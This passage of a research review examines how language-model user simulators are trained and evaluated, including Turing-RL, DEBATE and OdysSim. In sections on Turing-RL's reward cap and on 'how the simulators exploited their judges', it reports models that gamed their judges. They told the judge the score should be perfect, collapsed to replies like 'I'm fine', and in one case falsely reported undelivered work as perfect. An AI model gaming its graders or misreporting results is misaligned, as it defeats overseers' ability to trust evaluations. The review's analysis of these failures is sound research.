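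The most surprising result is that HumanLM scored nearly as well with only the communication field, which describes how a person writes, as it did with the full profile. For the untrained model, the most useful field was values, as expected on a forum about moral dilemmas. Choi's explanation for HumanLM's result is that it uses the communication field both to infer the person's states and to turn them into a response. The field may also reveal opinions, because the instructions for writing profiles require quotations from the user's posts as evidence. For example, a profile that quotes a sarcastic remark about lazy husbands to illustrate someone's tone would also help a simulator predict that person's opinion of another husband accused of laziness.

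A third possibility is that most of HumanLM's score comes from the post rather than the profile. If most commenters would side with the father whose stepdaughters hid the passport, a simulator can do well by siding with him, whichever commenter it is imitating. Ahn and colleagues found this problem with digital twins in survey data. Ruling it out would require measuring how far HumanLM's score falls when it is given an empty profile or somebody else's, and Choi reports neither test.

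### Real and synthetic training data

HumanLM's developers first tried to train simulators on responses written by other models, which are cheaper to obtain. They gave up after about a month, for reasons Wu and Khatua describe in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* One problem was that the responses lacked variety. A model asked to comment on a Reddit post about whether politics and social media are ruining people's lives gave a balanced answer. With a better prompt it took a side, but gave much the same reasons each time. Real users mocked the poster, analysed how Reddit had become political, or objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

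The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning on 10,000 synthetic responses and on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding the model for text similar to the response it was supposed to reproduce. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic data but hardly moved on the real data, so a developer who looked only at the synthetic results would have thought the method worked.

Wu and Khatua trace the difference to how predictable the texts are. They measured the probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to each response. Text by GPT-4o-mini was about as probable as Qwen3-8B's own, while human responses were less probable on average and their probabilities varied much more. Kang and colleagues found a similar contrast between people's messages and those of tuned models.

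This is good evidence that progress at imitating synthetic data is a poor guide to progress at imitating people. It is weaker evidence that real data produces better simulators, since training on real data barely raised the reward either. The reward measured text similarity, so the experiment does not show what would happen to HumanLM's state scores on synthetic data. HumanLM learns from real responses, but it still depends on other models' output, because one model writes the profiles and another determines which states the responses express.

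### What fine-tuning changed in the DEBATE benchmark

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) checks more directly whether imitation teaches opinions, because its participants reported their own. The researchers put 2,792 people in the US into groups of four and gave each group one of 107 statements to discuss, such as "Angels are real" or "Euthanasia can be justified". Participants privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale. Over three rounds, they wrote a short public post and chatted for four minutes with each of the other members in turn. Then they rated the statement again.

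To play these participants, the simulators received each person's demographic details, first rating with an explanation, and first post. Without further training, simulators in the same group agreed with each other too quickly. In a subset of 39 groups, the distance between the highest and lowest private ratings shrank by an average of 0.08 points among real people and 0.69 points among people simulated by Llama 3.1 8B. Making the model's output more or less random did not remove the effect.

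The first version of the DEBATE paper supported the view that imitation teaches only style. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on discussions of seven of the statements. When GPT-4o-mini then simulated full conversations for groups it had not seen, its average error in message length fell by about three quarters, but its error in stance rose from 1.26 to 1.41 points. But for statements it had not seen, its stance error fell in two of three kinds of simulation.

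A revised version reverses the conclusion. Chuang and colleagues trained three small models on much more data, and scored the public posts and private ratings instead of the chat messages. The table shows the private ratings before and after fine-tuning, for statements the models had not seen in training. The last column gives the change in disagreement within a group, measured by the standard deviation of its members' ratings. Among real people, the change was −0.08.

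| Model | Error in final opinion | Error in change of opinion | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.82 → 1.04 | 1.79 → 0.99 | −0.47 → −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.47 → 1.17 | 1.38 → 1.18 | −0.67 → −0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.62 → 1.28 | 1.43 → 1.25 | −0.62 → −0.20 |

Fine-tuning reduced error on 35 of 36 measures across all three models, public and private opinions, and new groups and new statements. Imitation can therefore teach a model something about what people think. Llama's wording also improved, with message length and word overlap moving closer to the human responses in all eight comparisons. Similarity of meaning rose when the model simulated whole discussions, but fell when it had the real conversation so far and had to predict what the person would write next.

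The remaining errors are large, since one point on this scale separates "probably agree" from "certainly agree", or leaning one way from leaning the other. Fine-tuned groups also still converged too much on new statements, and the Qwen groups converged nearly four times as much as real groups. Chuang and colleagues note that DeGroot's model, a formula in which people move towards a weighted average of others' opinions, can be competitive with language models at predicting stances, though it produces no text.

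It is unclear why the two versions disagree, because the data, the models and the measures all changed. The first round of training may have gone badly. When the fine-tuned Llama simulated full conversations for new groups, only 38% of its messages were on topic, down from 73% before training. In the revised version, about 95% of its responses were valid.

The revised results are compatible with the imitator's failure on Humanual, because the simulators in DEBATE were given each person's initial opinion on the statement. When Chuang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini neither that opinion nor the first post, its groups converged about twice as much. Fine-tuning may mainly have trained the models to keep a stated opinion, as people tend to do. On Humanual, a simulator has to predict what someone will think of a new post from a summary of what they wrote about other things, and word-by-word imitation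 helped little with that.

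## Turing-RL and training to be mistaken for a person

HumanLM's developers compared each simulated reply with the one the person actually wrote. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, object that the same person in the same situation could have said many different things. Someone who has just asked a chatbot where rain comes from might next ask about the water cycle or about drinking rainwater, and a simulator that picks the other question has not necessarily misunderstood the person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a simulator, Turing-RL, to write replies that a judge cannot tell from the person's own. The idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test machines by whether an evaluator could distinguish their answers from a human's.

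### How the reward works

During training, a model judge (Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B) reads some of the user's earlier conversations, the current one, and two possible next replies in random order. One is real and the other is simulated. The judge's score $s$ runs from 1, when it is sure that the real reply is the human one, to 7, when it is sure that the simulated reply is. A score of 4 means that it cannot tell. The reward is

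$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

A score of 1 therefore gives a reward of 0, a 4 gives 0.5, and a 5, 6 or 7 gives 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated much more human than the real ones, which is a form of reward hacking. The cap weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because a reply rated slightly more human than the real one (5) still gets a higher reward than one rated equally human (4).

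The judge gives each reply up to one point for responding to something in the conversation, one for having a purpose that is plausible for this user, and one for matching the user's style and length. It then subtracts penalties for faults such as sounding like an assistant. The difference between the two replies' totals determines its score, $s$. In one training example, a chatbot had explained where rain comes from and offered to say more about the water cycle. The user's real reply was "is it safe to drink the rain", and the simulator's was "What is the water cycle?"

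| | Real reply | Simulated reply |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the conversation | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Plausible purpose | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Style and length | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The judge gave this pair a 3, so the reward was 0.33. Nearly all of the difference came from style, because this user tends to write in lower case and leave out question marks. If the simulator had asked the same question in the user's style and received full marks for style, the totals would have been 2.8 and 2.7, giving a score of 4 and a reward of 0.5.

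Wang and colleagues compared this reward with two others that depend on the recorded reply. The similarity reward is modelled on HumanLM's score for a whole response, without the separate training on states, so the comparison does not include HumanLM itself. For the log-probability reward, the model first writes some reasoning $z$ about what the user might say, and the reward is the average log probability of the words in the real reply $y_\star$:

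$$r = \frac{1}{|y_\star|}\log p(y_\star \mid \text{context}, \text{user}, z)$$

In the rain example, this rewards reasoning that makes the question about drinking rain more likely. The question about the water cycle would score low on the similarity reward, however well it matched the user's style.

All three simulators started from the same copy of Qwen3-8B, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on real replies. The chat data came from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants in 75 countries talked to various chatbots. Wang and colleagues used data from 1,288 of these participants, keeping 128 of them out of training and testing the simulators on 880 of their messages. The Reddit data covered 1,282 users of 14 forums, with a test set of 267 comments from two forums that the models had not seen in training. For each user, the simulators received a short persona and a few earlier conversations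 or threads.

### Results with model judges and people

A different judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the tests on the same scale from 1 to 7. Turing-RL did better than the other simulators on both datasets. It averaged about 4.3 on chat, slightly above the point where the judge cannot tell the simulator from a person, and between about 3.5 and 3.8 on Reddit, depending on the version. Training with the similarity reward was not significantly better than fine-tuning alone. OpenAI's GPT-5, a much more capable model, scored little better than Qwen3-8B with no further training, because its replies tended to be long and hedged.

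Wang and colleagues also recruited 360 people online. Each participant read the histories of ten users and, for each user, chose which of two replies the user had written. This gave 600 choices per simulator on each dataset. The table shows how often participants chose the simulated reply.

| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
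| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

The margin of error is about five or six points. Turing-RL, which rewards the simulator for being convincing, was significantly better than fine-tuning alone on both datasets. On chat, it was also better than rewarding the simulator for similarity to what the user said, but on Reddit people found the two methods equally convincing.

If people could not tell the replies apart, they would choose the simulated one 50% of the time. By that standard, fine-tuning alone had already succeeded on chat, and Turing-RL's 57% is further from 50%. Participants noticed some difference between its replies and the real ones, but took it as a sign that the simulated reply was human.

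Turing-RL's replies scored about as high on similarity to the real ones as the replies of the simulator trained for similarity, and higher than the fine-tuned model's. Wang and colleagues conclude that training for indistinguishability does not sacrifice content. The evidence is weak, because Turing-RL scored only about 3 to 5 out of 100 and so had very little similarity to lose. Wang and colleagues did not measure how high a person would score.

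### What fooling a judge proves

Indistinguishability would be a very demanding standard if the judge were perfect. A judge that knew how likely the person and the simulator were to write every possible reply would do no better than chance only if those probabilities were identical. The simulator would then express each opinion as often as the person would. Real judges see just a few old conversations and one pair of replies, so they can only judge which reply seems more typical of the user.

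This favours simulators that are too typical. In group A from the earlier example, 80% of people would answer yes. A judge who knows this figure might pick the yes as the human's answer whenever the two answers differ, and toss a coin when they are the same. The sampling simulator, which says yes 80% of the time, fools this judge in 50% of cases. The majority simulator, which always says yes, fools the judge in 60% of cases, made up of half of the 80% where the real person also says yes and all of the 20% where the person says no.

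The cap does not solve this problem. If the judge gives a 5 when the simulated answer is more typical, a 4 when the answers are the same and a 3 when the real answer is more typical, the majority simulator gets an average reward of 0.53 and the sampling simulator 0.50. A judge that kept track of many answers would notice that the majority simulator never says no, but Turing-RL's judge is shown one pair at a time and does not learn during training. Wang and colleagues report no measure that would reveal a loss of variety, so it is unclear whether this happened, though it would be one explanation for the 57%.

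A model that fools one judge may not fool another, as UserLM-2.0 showed. Turing-RL did better, as its gains carried over to a second model judge and to people, but nobody has trained a detector specifically to recognise it.

A simulated reply can also sound like the user but take a different side. In one published example, a user complained that people no longer know how to talk to one another and suggested that technology companies could be to blame. Turing-RL's reply matched the user's lower-case letters and missing apostrophe, but it said that we have the technology to connect and asked why we don't try harder. This shifts the blame from the companies to ordinary people. The fine-tuned model blamed the rise of technology, which is closer to what the user said.

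That is only one example, and Wang and colleagues could reply that the user might have said the same thing on another day, which is impossible to check from the recorded conversation. A person could indeed have said many things, but this makes it harder to show that a particular reply is wrong. Researchers could address this by showing simulated replies to the users themselves and asking whether they agree with them, much as HumanLM's developers had participants rate replies against their own.

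A further experiment suggests that the judge's verdict depends little on what the user thinks. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Turing-RL that received only the persona, without the user's earlier messages. The persona mostly describes writing habits, and the instructions for producing it exclude one-off opinions and any values that the user doesn't state repeatedly. This version was about as good at fooling the judge as the version that also received the messages, but it matched the content of the real replies less well.

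A model's human-sounding style can also hide its failure to notice what has happened. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that asked an AI agent for logo and banner images. The agent delivered no image files, but the simulated user wrote, in convincingly casual lower case, that the result was perfect.

### The Computational Turing Test

In most of the comparisons by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real reply at least as often as a majority vote of the participants did. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a contrasting result, in which people recognised which role a speaker was playing with about 91% accuracy, compared with about 69% for the best model judge. Models may therefore be better than people at noticing machine-written text, but worse at noticing that a reply doesn't fit the speaker.

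A classifier trained on both human and AI text can find differences that people miss. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating particular users. They then trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. When the models were given only a persona, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With better prompts and selection of the most human-looking replies, its accuracy fell to roughly 70–80%. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) used human judges instead, and found that simulated Reddit discussions could pass for real ones.

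Pagan and colleagues also tested which additions to the prompt made replies harder to detect. Ten examples of the user's own writing lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2–6 points, and relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2–10. A persona made almost no difference. Fine-tuning made some models harder to detect and others easier. Pretrained models were generally harder to detect than assistant-tuned ones, and a 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than small ones. The most persistent clues were emotional, such as how hostile or positive a reply was.

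The researchers' most striking claim is that sounding human and saying what the person said are competing goals. To measure the second, they scored how similar each simulated reply was in meaning to the real one, using a program that places texts with related meanings close together. The prompts that made replies hardest to detect as simulated also lowered the typical similarity, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

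They then had each model write 20 replies to every post and chose one in two different ways.

| Choice among the replies | Similarity on X | Similarity on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Closest in meaning to the real reply | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Most likely to pass as human | 0.17 | 0.19 |

This part of the experiment suggests that looking human and being close in meaning are nearly unrelated, so it does not support the claim that they conflict. Choosing the most human-looking reply left similarity almost unchanged, and choosing the closest in meaning did not generally make replies easier to detect. The two methods picked the same reply in about 5–10% of cases. Two random choices among 20 would coincide in 5% of cases, and if the goals conflicted, the overlap should have been lower than that.

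Similarity does fall with better prompts, but this may be because the replies become more specific rather than less human. A bland reply that repeats the topic of the post will be fairly similar to almost anything a person might say about it, while a more human reply makes a specific joke or complaint that will usually differ from the one the person made. Similarity is also a poor measure of whether opinions match, because two replies that take opposite sides on the same tax can be very similar in topic and vocabulary.

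On this reading, the study is compatible with Turing-RL. If human-likeness and content are mostly separate, training for one need not damage or improve the other. The methods also differed. Pagan and colleagues chose the most human-looking reply by features such as word length, punctuation and sentiment, while Turing-RL's judge also assessed whether a reply responded to the conversation and had a plausible purpose. Turing-RL's reward can therefore make a simulator's replies somewhat more relevant, which a classifier based only on surface features could not do.

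### Measuring style without a judge

Measuring style separately can help show how much of a simulator's success comes from it. Konnelly and colleagues, at the communications company Dialpad, wrote eight customer personas, including an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. They described each persona once in the usual way, with adjectives and example phrases, and once by specifying how often the customer should hedge, ask questions, use capitals and so on, with rules against slipping into an assistant's voice. Ten models played the customers in conversations with customer-service agents.

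The researchers used two measures that need no model judge. The first is the probability that two conversations by the same persona have more similar letter sequences than two by different personas. The second is how closely the order of personas by how often they use a feature matches the intended order, with 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed order. The table shows how the results for three of the models changed when they received the specified rates instead of adjectives.

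| Model | Same persona more similar | Agreement with specified style |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.24 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.02 → 0.02 |

Scores below 0.5 on the first measure probably result from the study's design, not from the model reversing the personas. Each persona went through each of an agent's five scenarios once, so two conversations by the same persona never shared a scenario. Some conversations by different personas did, which made them more alike.

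Konnelly and colleagues found that matching a specified style did not make a simulator natural. The models kept repeating the same thanks, or always put "um" at the start of a sentence. The study's measures do not capture meaning or whether the simulated customer pursues the right goal, and they compare the simulators with invented personas, not real customers. The measures are useful mainly as a check. For example, if Turing-RL's scores rose only as much as its match to users' writing habits, that would suggest that it had learned little else.

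Excessive consistency can also affect the conclusions of an experiment. In Gröner and Chiou (2026), *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, GPT-4o and 30 people edited summaries to suit a particular audience, while two algorithms designed to learn their preferences wrote summaries for them. GPT-4o's edits for children averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for people, who often just deleted sentences. Its style was also more extreme and consistent, so the algorithms needed only one example to learn it. In the simulation, both algorithms appeared to work, but Gröner and Chiou concluded from the human experiment that neither was worth using.

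The human results are not very secure. One of the algorithms did improve over time among the eight people who used it, but Gröner and Chiou suspected that these participants were tired and making little effort. They also excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, including 16 who had left the first summary unchanged, as some real users may do. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Still, the experiment shows how a simulator with a recognisable style could make a product look better than it is.

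A more direct test of behaviour is to change the situation and see whether the simulator reacts as the person would. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) did this in *SWE-WhatIf* with 89 recorded sessions in which developers directed AI coding agents. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the real developer had objected to, and another told to avoid them. If the simulator is faithful, the second agent should do more of the work with less correction.

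One simulator in this test followed a script of the developer's own messages. Its replies scored 51.3 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, close to the 53.2 scored by the researchers' simulator, which tracked what the developer wanted and why. But with the scripted simulator, the more careful agent won only 55.6% of comparisons, which was not significantly better than chance. With the researchers' simulator it won 66.3%, and it still won 62.9% when information about the developer's writing style was removed. When an agent did something new, the scripted simulator mostly accepted it or told the agent to continue. No real developers took part in the replays, so the results depend on the assumption that they would have objected to the same actions again.

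## OdysSim and training on many kinds of human behaviour

UserLM, HumanLM and Turing-RL each learned from a few kinds of text, mostly chat messages and online comments. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a general simulator on 62 datasets at once, in what they describe as the largest open effort of its kind. The final model, OSIM-8B, has only 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On the team's benchmark of 23 tasks, it scored about as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then among the most capable models.

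### The corpus and the added personas

The corpus holds 21.4 million interactions from sources including ChatGPT logs, Reddit threads, debates in the UK Parliament, US Supreme Court hearings, tennis press conferences, scripts from the sitcom *Friends*, and people's responses in survey and psychology experiments. Where a person talks to a chatbot, the model learns to write the person's messages, as UserLM did. Models rather than people wrote several of the datasets, including tutoring dialogues and negotiations. The researchers also filtered out toxic conversations, so the model had fewer examples of abusive behaviour to learn from.

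The training data is less varied than the number of interactions suggests, because a single dataset of individual preferences, AlignX, makes up 69% of the examples. Zhou and colleagues sampled AlignX at 0.03 times its normal rate and ended training after about 4.6 million examples.

Many conversations came with no description of the speakers, so GPT-5.4 mini wrote a persona prompt for each side, with two to five sentences on the speaker's role, goal, background and style. It saw only the first 60% of each conversation, so that the persona could not reveal the ending. But for earlier messages, the persona may contain information from the message that the model has to predict. If someone opens by asking for a cheap hotel in Lisbon, the persona might mention that the speaker wants one. In real use, the persona would have to be written without seeing those messages.

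The personas did affect what the model learned. When the researchers removed them from the training data of a small model, its perplexity on held-out text rose by 13% overall and by 25% on role-play, but by only 1% on reasoning about mental states. Some of the personas' benefit may come from the leaked information.

Zhou and colleagues count 1.09 million distinct personas. They searched the prompts for words from lists of occupations, traits, demographic groups and ways of speaking, and counted each combination of matches as a persona. A young, passionate teacher and a young, calm teacher would count as two personas.

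### What imitation changed

The first stage of training, called midtraining, was very large-scale supervised fine-tuning of the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B, which had no assistant tuning. It lowered perplexity on held-out conversations from 14.23 to 7.62. Extra training alone does not explain this fall, because in a comparison with a 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary assistant data lowered overall perplexity from 12.00 to 9.20, while the human-behaviour corpus lowered it to 5.28.

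The model's style also moved much closer to that of people.

| | People | After the first stage | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 23 | 18 | 83 |
| Responses with Markdown formatting | 2.9% | 1.6% | 23.9% |
| Responses with em dashes | 2.1% | 0.5% | 40.7% |
| Responses with bullet points | 2.0% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Stock phrases such as "I'd be happy to" | 6.4% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

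The midtrained model's writing was a little shorter and plainer than people's, and GPT-5.5 used stock phrases almost exactly as often as people did. On HumT, an automatic measure of how human a text sounds, the score rose from 2.1 to 13.4 in the first stage and fell to 11.9 after the second.

The first stage also raised the benchmark average from 26.9 to 41.1, with gains on 18 of the 23 tasks. The five that did not improve were a test of reproducing students' mistakes and four of the six Humanual datasets (chat, email, politics and Reddit opinions), where responses are scored on their content. The model had learned to write more like people, but the content of its responses had moved further from what particular people said. Wu and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Humanual.

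Training on many kinds of behaviour made the model more versatile, but there is little sign that learning one kind helped with another. Zhou and colleagues trained small specialist models on one category each, such as conversation or social skills. Each did best on its own category, and its perplexity on other categories was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times that of the specialists trained on them. A model trained on all the categories did almost as well as each specialist on its own category, but not better.

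### One expert per task

In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each benchmark task, typically on about 1,000 prompts. For tasks with fixed answers, the reward depended on getting the answer right. For several others, they used a method from *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A model judge scores each response and writes a critique of it, and the simulator tries again with the critique in its prompt. Training then reinforces the better responses from both rounds, so that the simulator eventually does well without a critique.

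In one exercise, a simulated seller who needed at least $17.30 haggled with a buyer called Samuel. An early critique was about the seller's dismissive language, and a later one was about its complicated bonus schemes. Sun and colleagues found that training with critiques produced an average score of 72.6 across ten tasks, compared with 67.8 for reinforcement learning on scores alone.

Combining the experts into one model was difficult. Training a single model on all the tasks together worked less well, and averaging the experts' parameters did not reliably preserve what they had learned. The researchers instead had each expert answer its training prompts eight times, kept the highest-scoring responses, and fine-tuned the midtrained model on 58,702 of them. The resulting model, OSIM-8B, generally scored below the separate experts, which again suggests that these tasks do not draw on one shared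 skill.

The table shows the benchmark average for different starting models and stages.

| Starting model | Untrained | First stage only | Second stage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained | 47.8 | 39.4 | 60.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | 26.9 | 41.1 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, assistant-tuned | 48.3 | 43.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |

OSIM-8B's score is the 64.6 in the middle row. Most of the gain came from the second stage, which would have reached 63.8 without midtraining. The rise from 26.9 to 41.1 with midtraining alone is less impressive than it looks. The smaller pretrained model scored 47.8 with no further training, so the 8B model probably started low because it failed to follow the tests' instructions. In the other two rows, midtraining alone lowered the score.

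The highest average, 66.0, belongs to a version that started from an assistant and skipped midtraining. This fits poorly with the researchers' argument that assistant tuning makes models poor simulators. The experts were also trained from assistants, and even OSIM-8B finished its training by imitating those experts. However, the benchmark rewards following instructions, and a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

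### Where OSIM-8B leads and where it lags

OSIM-8B scored 64.6, below Gemini 3.1 Pro (64.8), GPT-5.5 (65.2) and Claude Opus 4.7 (65.5). It came first or joint first on eight tasks, more than any of these models, but on five of the eight it tied or led by a point or less. OSIM-8B had learned from experts in each task, while the general models had no special training for the tasks.

| Task | Pretrained | First stage | Both stages | Best general model |
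|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLLM: the tests from the UserLM study | 31.0 | 49.5 | 90.1 | 72.1 |
| MirrorBench: writing like a real chatbot user | 13.9 | 49.1 | 68.3 | 63.7 |
| Sotopia-Hard: pursuing goals in conversation | 21.4 | 45.6 | 49.2 | 32.4 |
| BehaviorChain: a persona's next action | 18.0 | 42.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| TwinVoice: picking a given person's reply | 19.0 | 25.0 | 68.0 | 86.0 |
| Paratomi: tracking false beliefs | 19.0 | 72.0 | 83.0 | 99.0 |
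| Social-R1: social reasoning | 37.0 | 42.0 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| SocSci210: a survey participant's ratings | 46.6 | 68.1 | 75.1 | 78.0 |

The second stage raised scores most on role-play tasks, by an average of 31.5 points, followed by conversation tasks, by 21.0. OSIM-8B has a clear lead only on the first three tasks in the table, which provide limited evidence about behavioural accuracy. UserLLM scores models on staying in the user's role and evading detection as AI. Sotopia-Hard gives two simulated people private goals and has a judge rate their conversation without comparing it to a human one, so a high score may indicate a skilful negotiator more than a typical one.

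MirrorBench combines measures of vocabulary with a judge's ratings of realism. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a real user asked why lightning strikes, then asked for a version suitable for an eight-year-old. GPT-5.4, playing the user, began by asking the chatbot to make it even simpler, before the chatbot had explained anything. The judge still rated the conversation 0.82 out of 1 for similarity to the real one and gave it full marks for sounding human, and the simulation lost only in a blind comparison with the real conversation.

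OSIM-8B lags most clearly on reasoning about other people's beliefs. In these tasks the model must work out, for example, where Alice thinks Bob thinks an object is after some of the characters have left the room. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model needs more training in reasoning. A low score doesn't necessarily make it a worse simulator, since the tests are scored on correct answers and real people sometimes get such puzzles wrong. But a simulator that fails to track who knows what will also make mistakes that people wouldn't.

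SocSci210 tests more directly whether simulators learn what people think, because the model has to predict the rating that a particular participant gave. The assistant-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 73.6 with no extra training, and the model that went through both training stages scored only 1.5 points higher. Most tasks had just 100 test examples, too few to establish a difference that small.

### How the simulators exploited their judges

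During reinforcement learning on Sotopia, the simulators began adding remarks about the scoring to their dialogue. Instead of treating the other character better, a simulated person might say that the relationship score should be perfect. These remarks apparently influenced the ratings of the judge, which reads the whole conversation and rates several aspects of it. Zhou and colleagues found such remarks in about 20–25% of cases.

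They then added a second language model to detect these remarks and penalised the simulator for making them, and the rate fell to nearly zero. But the rate was measured with the same detector used in training, so subtler appeals to the judge could have gone unnoticed.

The written critiques may have contributed to the problem, although the researchers did not test this. One critique in the haggling exercise explained what the relationship score rewards and what a +4 or +5 would require. Such feedback helps the simulator improve the conversation, but it also provides information about the scoring system.

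On Humanual and on CoSER, a task about playing characters from novels, the judge originally subtracted points for mistakes. The Humanual simulators converged on replies such as "I'm okay" or "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. On CoSER, response lengths became badly distorted.

A formula that Sun and colleagues used for CoSER shows how this can happen. The judge lists the flaws in a dialogue of $N$ turns and grades each from 1 to 5. If the grades add up to $F$, the score is

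$$100 - 5\,(F - 0.3N)$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. Suppose an ambitious 14-turn dialogue has three flaws, graded 4, 4 and 3. Its score is 100 − 5 × (11 − 4.2) = 66. A dull dialogue of the same length with one flaw graded 4 scores the full 100. Nothing in the formula rewards a good line.

The researchers replaced the error count with a rubric. For Humanual, they also rewarded the simulator for matching the length of the real response and for using the same words. The replies stopped collapsing, and their lengths became much more realistic. But these added rewards measure surface style, so the more realistic lengths are weak evidence that the simulator understood people better.

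Zhou and colleagues noticed these failures because they tracked response length and checked for suspicious remarks, and because "I'm fine" is obviously a bad answer to a news story. A simulator that always gave the most common opinion, with the right length and tone, would be harder to detect.

### How much the scores depend on the judge

The researchers used OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano as the default judge in both training and testing, except for CoSER, where they used GPT-5.4 for both. Reward hacking in training would therefore count as progress in the test. HumanLM's developers reduced this risk by testing with a different judge.

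OSIM-8B came first on eight tasks, and at least seven of them are scored partly or wholly by a model judge. The eighth, a document-writing task, barely distinguishes between models, since even the pretrained model with no further training scored 79.6 against OSIM-8B's 84.1. OSIM-8B never came first on the tasks with fixed answers. The judge may explain this pattern, but so may the type of task, because the judged tasks are mostly the conversational ones, where general assistants are weakest. Retesting with a judge from another company would help separate the two explanations.

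Earlier checks of these tests against human opinion are only partly reassuring. Sun and colleagues report that, as judges for CoSER, GPT-4o agreed with people 68.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 77.5%. GPT-4o did worse than a simple count of overlapping words, which ignores meaning and reached 75.3%. Sun and colleagues found no human check of the model judge in the UserLM tests. None of the checks that name a judge involved GPT-5 nano.

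Humanual results can change a lot with the scoring. HumanLM beat Qwen3-8B by 13.2 to 9.5 in the original tests, but in the OdysSim tests it averaged 36.0, slightly below the assistant-tuned Qwen3-8B's 37.5. OSIM-8B's average of 44.9 therefore cannot be compared with the original scores.

The reversal is partly unfair to HumanLM, because OdysSim tested the version trained only on Reddit opinions. Even on that dataset, though, HumanLM scored 37.4 against Qwen3-8B's 37.2, compared with 25.6 against 18.7 in the original tests. The judge, the scoring instructions and the sample of test posts all differed, so these figures can't show which of them narrowed the lead.

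### Customer service outside the benchmark

Zhou and colleagues also tested OSIM-8B as a simulated customer, a role it was not specifically trained for. The test comes from the same team's *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 451 people played customers in 165 shop and airline tasks. An index from 0 to 100 combines several comparisons between simulated customers and these people. The row for people shows how well separate groups of them agreed.

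| Simulated customer | Reactions to the agent | Communication style | Gap in the agent's success rate | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5 | 87.4 | 8 points | 92.7 |
| OSIM-8B | 93.2 | 46.4 | 26 points | 75.4 |
| OSIM-8B, first stage only | 76.1 | 45.5 | 36 points | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.6 | 45.1 | 12 points | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, assistant-tuned | 80.3 | 50.5 | 29 points | 71.4 |
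| UserLM-8B | 80.0 | 30.8 | 14 points | 62.0 |

This is stronger evidence than the benchmark, because the setting was new to the model and the behavioural measures don't rely on the judge that trained it. OSIM-8B scored 93.2 for reactions, the highest of any simulator and almost equal to the human ceiling. The measure uses word lists and text patterns to compare how often simulated and real customers, as groups, express emotion, accuse the agent or change tactics. The score therefore shows that OSIM-8B produced these reactions about as often as people did, but it doesn't show whether the model expressed anger when a real customer would.

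OSIM-8B's score for communication style remained far from the human level and slightly below that of the assistant-tuned Qwen3-8B, so the stylistic gains from the first stage did not carry over to this setting. The agent's success rate with OSIM-8B differed from its success rate with people by 26 points on average, about twice the gap for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with no special training as a simulator. DeepSeek-V3.1 also had the highest overall index, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its results on the success rate and on a survey about the conversation. OSIM-8B has the better average on the four measures of behaviour, but the success rate may matter most to a company testing an agent.

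The customer-service test supports starting from a pretrained model more strongly than the benchmark did. A version of OSIM that began as an assistant had a slightly higher benchmark average than OSIM-8B, but scored well below it on this test, with 83.6 on reactions and 71.4 overall. OSIM-8B's near-human result for reactions is also not typical of the method, since the two finished 4-billion-parameter versions scored 82.2 and 62.1.

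### Whose behaviour the model learned

Zhou and colleagues warn that a model that better simulates average human behaviour may not better simulate any specific population. The corpus over-represents English-language internet sources and Western cultures, and most of it is text people typed for an audience, which may differ from what they do in private. The researchers advise users to label the model's output as synthetic and treat it as a behavioural baseline, not a representative sample of people.

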